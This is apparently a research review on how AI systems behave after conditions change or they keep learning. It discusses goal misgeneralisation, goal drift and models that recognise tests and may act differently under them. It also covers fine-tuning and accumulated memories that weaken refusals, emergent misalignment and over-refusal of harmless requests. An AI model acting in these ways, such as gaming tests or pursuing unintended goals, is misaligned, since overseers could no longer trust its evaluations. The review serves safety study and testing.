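Updating a model can improve it a great deal and still leave it inaccurate. *Predictive Repair Management Using a Multi-Head Attention Transformer and Online Learning* (2026) describes a model trained on vehicle repair records from 2013 to 2020 and tested on predicting how long repairs would take in mid-2021. Further training on four months of recent records raised its accuracy from 19.55% to 34.08%. The paper reports this as a 74.3% improvement, which is correct as a ratio, but the updated model was still wrong about two times in three. The comparison was also only with the same model left unchanged.

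Updating a model can also make it worse, even when it learns from real results. *AI-Driven Predictive Maintenance with Environmental Context Integration for Connected Vehicles* (2026) describes a model that was trained on simulated vehicles to predict when a vehicle would need servicing, then adapted to four real ones. For services due to wear, adaptation halved the average error, to 12.2 days, but one vehicle's predictions got worse. Its records came from just after a service, when worn parts had been renewed, and the adapted model became overconfident that the vehicle was healthy. The study covered only four vehicles and 11 services, too few to show how common this is. But recent data can mislead when they cover an unusual period, so it is safer to keep the original model and check each update against later results before relying on it.

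### Fixed strategies when the rules of a game change

Some systems can't update in time, so their operators need to know how well a fixed strategy will perform after a change. In *Characterizing Robustness of Strategies to Novelty in Zero-Sum Open Worlds*, Kejriwal, Thomas and Li (2026) tested 30 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma under 20 payoff changes, and ten poker strategies under five rule changes. The strategies could respond to their opponents' moves, but they received no information about the change and did not learn from it.

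In each round of the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each normally earns 6 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 10 and the other earns nothing. The experimenters scored each strategy relative to its opponents, with 0.5 meaning that it did as well as they did.

Multiplying every payoff by 100 had no effect, but a change that gave the largest payoff to a lone cooperator favoured the strategies that cooperated most. Always cooperating and always defecting were the least stable strategies, with scores from about 0.35 to 0.65 depending on the change. Tit-for-Tat, which cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move, scored nearly the same under every change. Overall, 28 of the 30 strategies did significantly better or worse than before.

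Tit-for-Tat's stability follows largely from the experimenters' use of a relative score. Rounds in which only the opponent defects alternate with rounds in which only Tit-for-Tat defects, so their numbers differ by at most one and the two players' totals stay almost level whatever the payoffs are. The score therefore doesn't show when a change leaves both players worse off. For example, one change lowered the payoff for mutual cooperation to 1 and raised the payoff for mutual defection to 6. Two Tit-for-Tat players would keep cooperating for 1 point a round when they could each get 6 by defecting, and both would still score 0.5.

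The poker results are weak evidence that random play is a good way to prepare for change. A strategy that acted at random had the highest average score after the changes, presumably because its play doesn't depend on the rules. But even before the changes, one of the more elaborate strategies ended up with only 24% of the money when it played against the random one, so the random strategy's high score may partly reflect weak opponents.

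Kejriwal and colleagues conclude that systems in open environments need to adapt. They found that fixed strategies are often fragile, but they tested no adaptive ones, so their results don't show how much adaptation would have helped or what drawbacks it would have had.

### When memory is worth its cost

A system that adapts by remembering has to weigh the value of its memories against the chance that they are out of date. *When Remembering and Planning Are Worth It* (Madani, Burns and colleagues, 2026) tests this trade-off with a simulated agent that has to find food on a grid every day. Overnight, some of the barriers disappear and new ones appear. The agent can see only the neighbouring cells, and it tracks its position by counting its steps, so its position estimate becomes less accurate when its movements go wrong.

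The simplest agents had almost no memory. They moved partly at random and partly toward the food, guided by a sense like smell. The most sophisticated ones remembered what they had found in each place, built a map from those memories, planned a route, and replanned when they met an unexpected barrier. The measure of success was the number of steps to the food.

On large grids with many barriers, planning agents needed less than a twentieth as many steps as simpler agents, provided that the barriers didn't change too quickly and the agent's estimate of its position wasn't too poor. The rate of change matters because it determines how long the agent's observations stay accurate. If 10% of the barriers disappear each night, a barrier the agent saw a week ago has a 48% chance of still being there. If 1% disappear, the chance is 93%. The comparison counts steps but not computation, so it overstates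 the advantage of planning where computation is slow or expensive.

Planning alone didn't work well, because on the first day, or after the food had moved, the agent had no useful destination to plan for and had to search. The best agents therefore held several strategies and switched to the next when the current one failed or ran out of time. Every strategy received every observation, so the map stayed up to date even while another strategy was in control. This design is useful for any strategy store, because a strategy that learns only when it is in use will be out of date when the system returns to it.

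*Epistemic Social Learning* (Shukla, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether a store should keep changing. Its agents play simple games against opponents whose behaviour can switch, and hold a small set of models of how opponents behave. After each move, an agent updates its estimate of which model fits its current opponent. It also revises the models themselves, more slowly, using evidence from all its opponents. No model's probability can fall below a set minimum, which keeps unused models available, much as the fixed-share update does for experts.

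Shukla and colleagues measured regret after the switch, which is the reward an agent lost by not making the best response. Over 12 games with three actions per player, this method had the lowest total regret of the online methods tested. One of the other methods was designed to handle switches but never updated its stored models, so the result is evidence for updating stored models rather than keeping them fixed. The study did not test systems trained on many opponents beforehand, or systems that detect a change and then learn new models.

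They also proved that the model which predicts best before a switch can be the worse one afterwards. Two types of opponent may react identically to everything an agent does now but require different responses later. A model that treats them as one type loses no accuracy until the opponents switch. Designers who decide what to store based on current accuracy may therefore discard a distinction they will need later.

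### Matching the approach to the change

The evidence favours different approaches depending on how much of the old behaviour still works and whether the system gets feedback on its performance. In the table, a change is small if the old strategy still mostly works afterwards, and large if the old strategy mostly fails but designers could have foreseen that kind of change. An unprecedented change is one that nobody prepared for. "Argument only" marks a recommendation that no direct comparison supports.

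The entry for recurring changes is less certain than it looks, because the SpeedRunner comparison found no clear difference in how well the methods retained old skills.

| Kind of change | If the system gets no feedback | If it gets prompt feedback | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Train on varied conditions beforehand | Keep a stable model and update a small part of it continually | The robot hand trained on wider ranges; *Streaming Failure Forecasting* |
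| Large but foreseeable | Train on that kind of change | Search a varied strategy store, or train broadly enough that the system learns to adapt | *LIBERO-Pro2.0*; the six-legged robot; LocoFormer |
| Recurring | Recognise the old conditions from the inputs and restore the strategy that suited them (argument only) | Keep old strategies, test them before use and go on revising them | Shukla and colleagues, in small games |
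| Unprecedented | Stop or hand over to a person, where stopping is safe (argument only) | Explore and learn in context; retrain if the change lasts (argument only for retraining) | ARC-AGI-3, for short games |

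## Whether aims and safeguards survive the change

A low success rate after a change doesn't show whether a system has lost the ability to do its task, like a robot that keeps falling over, or has kept its abilities but uses them for the wrong aim, like a robot that walks steadily to the wrong place. The second failure can be more dangerous, because a competent system can do a lot of harm before anything stops it.

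### An agent that ran past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) presents the first experimental examples of the second failure, goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but pursues a different goal from the one rewarded in training.

Their best-known example uses CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only reward. The training levels had many different layouts, but the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the experimenters then put the coin in random places, the agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

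The reward was correct, since the agent received it only for getting the coin. But "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in every training level, so the reward did not favour the first. This is shortcut learning in an agent. Friedl and colleagues prove more generally that training that doesn't distinguish between two goals may produce an agent with the wrong one.

A success rate can overstate how well an agent has learned the right goal. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained in this way got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the trained agent did slightly better because it avoided hazards, not because it sought out the coin.

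Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable to identify the agent's goal more precisely. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right. It had therefore learned to move right rather than to reach the wall. The part of the system that estimates future reward had learned something different, because it gave its highest values to positions at the wall.

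When 2% of the training levels had coins in random places, the agent was much more likely to pursue the coin. If an agent that ignores the coin still hits it by accident about 55% of the time in those levels, it would have missed the coin in less than 1% of all training levels. Such a small penalty was probably enough because going for the coin loses nothing in the other levels. The parcel machine's case is harder because relying on the padding makes it less accurate with the old supplier.

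*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was also enough. But in a maze where the agent had to find cheese, Langosco and colleagues had to vary the cheese's position over quite a large region before the agent stopped relying on it. How much variety training needs therefore depends on the task.

To distinguish a wrong goal from incompetence, they compared two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes:

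p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) · η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) · η(d)

In the first explanation, the agent pursues some reward R, and in the second, it follows a fixed rule d that serves no goal. η is the prior probability of each reward or rule. If the agent earns little of the intended reward but the first explanation predicts its path better, the failure counts as goal misgeneralisation. In a small grid world, the method assigned a 99.99% probability of goal pursuit to a policy that walked to the goal's old position, and 7% to one that got stuck.

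The calculation is impractical for large systems. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses the simpler check of measuring how well an agent does on the suspected wrong goal. Training never rewarded that goal directly, so if the agent scores high on it and low on the intended goal, this suggests a wrong aim.

### Goals in language-model agents

It is harder to tell what a language-model agent has learned to aim for, because its feedback may also be wrong, a problem the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls goal misspecification. In one experiment the report describes, feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct but no better at answering correctly. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) warns that agents can face the same problem over long tasks. Checking each step of an agent's reasoning helps in mathematics, but the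 review finds no proof that it would catch an agent pursuing the wrong objective.

*Institutional AI* (2026) describes an early and fairly harmless example of misgeneralisation in a language model. Gopher had learned to ask for missing values before working out an expression, and it then asked needless questions when no values were missing.

Recent experiments with agents mostly study goal drift, in which an agent gradually departs from a goal stated in its instructions. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents had to reduce emissions for 16 or 32 steps and then maximise profit for ten. Newer models consistently identified the new goal when the first phase ended, but most didn't follow it perfectly. With 32 steps in the first phase, GPT-5.1 was the only model that consistently got rid of all measured drift within the ten steps that followed.

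The agents' earlier behaviour seems to matter more than the length of the record. *Technical Report* (2025), an earlier study of goal drift, replaced the first phase with a long meaningless message, and the agents drifted little. The study concludes that agents drift mainly because they continue patterns from earlier in the conversation.

These results are only indirectly related to CoinRun, because the instructions stated the new goal and nobody had trained the agents on a reward that fitted two goals. The experiments show that an agent can identify its new goal and still act partly on the old one, but not that its original training gave it a wrong goal.

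### Passing a test and acting differently in use

A system can also behave well in every test and badly in use because its behaviour depends on which situation it recognises. The router described earlier is a conditional policy that works this way without any intent to deceive.

The parcel machine, for example, can pass its tests with both suppliers by using the logo on each box to decide whether to follow the sticker or reverse it. Then a third supplier arrives, whose logo resembles the second's but whose stickers are right 95% of the time. The machine reverses them and gets 5% of the parcels right. It has no concept of a test and is following the same policy as before, but the tests didn't include the situation in which that policy fails.

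Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found a similar pattern in GPT-4o. They trained it on recipes, 80% of them sound and 20% harmful, with all the harmful ones for one kind of dish. The model gave no harmful answers to general questions unrelated to cooking. When they reworded three of those questions to touch on the subject of the harmful recipes, it gave harmful answers 1.4%, 4.3% and 8.7% of the time, so testing with general questions alone would have missed the problem.

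A model may also detect that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. According to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), this could make test results misleading in either direction. The model might behave better because it is being tested, or worse because actions in a simulation have no real consequences.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six models it tested represent test prompts and real-use prompts differently. A simple classifier that read these internal signals scored above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But an internal difference doesn't have to affect behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) studied 37 open models and found only weak links between detecting a test, changing behaviour in response, and how easily others could control that change.

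Some evidence suggests that large changes in behaviour are uncommon. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models differed in compliance by more than 1% between observed and unobserved conditions. This makes it less likely that most models are deliberately gaming their tests. It is weaker evidence that test results will hold in use, because a conditional policy can fail even if the model doesn't recognise when it is being tested.

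Developers can check how realistic their tests are by comparing how often a model's responses mention being tested during safety evaluations and during real use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found similar rates in all but one evaluation, but notes that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) adds that such remarks do little harm to a test if the task itself prompts them, because the same task would prompt them in real use. They are a bigger concern when they are prompted by features that only the test environment has.

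### How harmless training can weaken refusals

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, can weaken this safeguard even if every example is harmless.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed this with GPT-3.5 Turbo. They fine-tuned it on Alpaca, a common collection of ordinary instructions and answers, then gave it 330 requests that developers' policies prohibit. GPT-4 gave 31.8% of the responses the worst safety rating. Adding examples of refusals to the training data reduced this to about 20–22%, but the model was still less safe than the original, and 1,000 examples worked no better than 250.

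They suggest that the model may have forgotten its safety training, as in catastrophic forgetting, or that learning to be more helpful may have conflicted with learning to refuse. Larger training steps and smaller batches generally made the damage worse, so some of the damage was avoidable.

Testing a model before fine-tuning can't guarantee that it will be safe afterwards, because its answers may not reveal how it will respond to an update. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) describes a "fragile" version of an older model, Llama 3.2-3B, that became much less safe after a single update on harmless data and remained so after hundreds more. The paper doesn't show how common such models are.

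### When narrow training changes behaviour broadly

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported a different effect, emergent misalignment. They trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user, and it began to give harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes this effect from weaker refusals, because the model can behave badly without being asked to.

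Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that the rate of misaligned answers in the original experiment was 20% on eight questions selected afterwards, but 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. They repeated the experiment with 240 prompts, comparing models trained on insecure code with the same models trained on secure code to account for the damage any fine-tuning can do. GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers rose by 13.4 percentage points. Among 12 open models, only two showed the effect with both random seeds, and each had more than 200 billion parameters.

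Smaller models can be affected too. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) produced the effect in a 14-billion-parameter model by training it on bad financial advice. The same model showed no strong change on a standard test of refusals, which supports treating the two problems separately. A developer who tests only refusals could miss the effect.

Researchers have tried several remedies:

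- **Stopping earlier.** Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learned the task before the wider effect appeared. In five of seven affected training runs, they could stop before any statistically significant effect and keep at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. In the other two, they kept 75% and 87%.
- **Smaller training steps.** For GPT-4o, these removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.
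- **Adding harmless data.** When Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful answers, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time in standard tests, even if 90% of the data was insecure code. When the prompts resembled the insecure-code examples, the rate was 22.3% with only 20% insecure code.
- **Retraining on harmless data afterwards.** After 10,000 harmless examples, misaligned answers had almost disappeared from standard tests. They still made up 0.41% of answers to prompts that resembled the harmful training.
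- **Presenting the bad behaviour as requested.** In inoculation prompting, instructions during training ask for the bad behaviour, so that the model is less likely to learn it as its normal conduct. This also gave much better results on standard tests, but some instructions with similar wording brought the behaviour back, including harmless ones.

The last three remedies can still be worth using, because they often reduced misalignment even under the more revealing prompts. Early stopping may have a similar weakness. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that in Schreiber and Goldstein's further tests, early stopping removed the effect in one model but only suppressed it in another.

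Apparent repairs can also depend on irrelevant details of the data. In Rao and colleagues' first experiment, about 40 examples of good advice seemed to correct the model and protect it against further bad training. But the good answers were longer than the bad ones. When the researchers made the lengths match, the rapid repair largely disappeared and the model could become misaligned again.

### Testing a system that keeps learning

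Most safety tests take place before release and describe a model whose weights will stay fixed. A 2026 opinion piece in Mint argues that, if a model keeps learning, such a test shows only what it could do on that day. A small model might also become much more capable while staying below the size limits that regulators use to decide which models need scrutiny. According to *In-Cell Learning* (2026), test reports, safety reviews and outside approvals all refer to one exact set of weights, so a developer who updates the model can make them invalid.

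The obvious response is to test again after each update. *Thomson* (2026) argues that these tests must show what changed from the starting model as well as how good the new one is. *RADE* (2026) proposes a simple measure for this:

D = P[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

Here x is a request, and g is the type of outcome a version of the system chooses, such as answering, refusing or asking a person. Suppose both versions refuse 100 of 1,000 test requests, but the new one answers 20 that the old one refused and refuses 20 that the old one answered. The refusal rate is still 10%, but D is 4%, and a developer can inspect the 40 requests whose outcomes changed. D doesn't detect answers that have become wrong or dangerous, so those need a separate check. *RADE* also recommends testing on fresh requests from changed conditions alongside a permanent test set.

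Repeated testing also makes it more likely that a harmful update will pass by luck. Suppose a developer proposes ten harmful updates, and each has a 5% chance of passing its test. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. To keep the total below 5%, the developer can allow a 2.5% chance of error on the first update and halve it for each later one. If each test has to show that fewer than one answer in 1,000 is harmful, the first would need about 3,700 answers with no harmful ones, and the tenth about 9,900.

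Reusing the same questions would undermine this calculation, because a developer can learn to make updates that pass them. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) compares a stored benchmark with two alternatives. One validates each update as it arrives, and the other permits only settings from a menu tested beforehand. The menu limits what can go wrong but also rules out any improvement that nobody anticipated.

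Limits on updates can also protect against bad data. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) warns that a model that absorbs new information quickly is easier to steer towards false beliefs. The system in *Enmo Safety* (2026) allows only seven types of change to its safety layer, saves a copy at every update and can restore any earlier version exactly. Restoring a version helps when a fault appears only after release, but somebody has to notice the fault first, and it doesn't undo what the system has already done.

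### Why freezing the weights isn't enough

A frozen model can also behave differently from how it did when its developers tested it, which is an objection to treating continual learning as a special danger. The parcel machine failed after the change of supplier even though the machine stayed the same. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that safeguards can become less effective when developers add documents or tools around a model.

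Memory can weaken safeguards even if the weights never change. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents collect written lessons from harmless tasks, using ReasoningBank and another memory system, and then gave the agents harmful browser tasks. The table shows the share of harmful tasks that agents with ReasoningBank carried out, and includes a control in which longer instructions replaced the lessons.

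| Model | No lessons | Lessons from harmless tasks | Longer instructions, no lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The control shows that the content of the lessons, not the length of the input, caused most of the rise. The lessons described how to complete tasks but seldom when to refuse them. With the other memory system, all seven models tested became less safe on all three benchmarks. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found a larger effect in one coding agent, whose refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 45% after it accumulated memories.

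These agents had fixed weights but growing memories, so they were not frozen systems. The results are strong evidence that freezing the weights doesn't preserve safeguards, but weaker evidence that safeguards decay when only the outside world changes. Freezing the weights still makes testing easier by removing one source of change. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends testing the complete system that will go into use, including its memory, tools and procedures.

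Such tests also need to include harmless requests. When Zhao and colleagues added lessons about refusing harmful tasks, the agents became safer but also refused more of the harmless ones.
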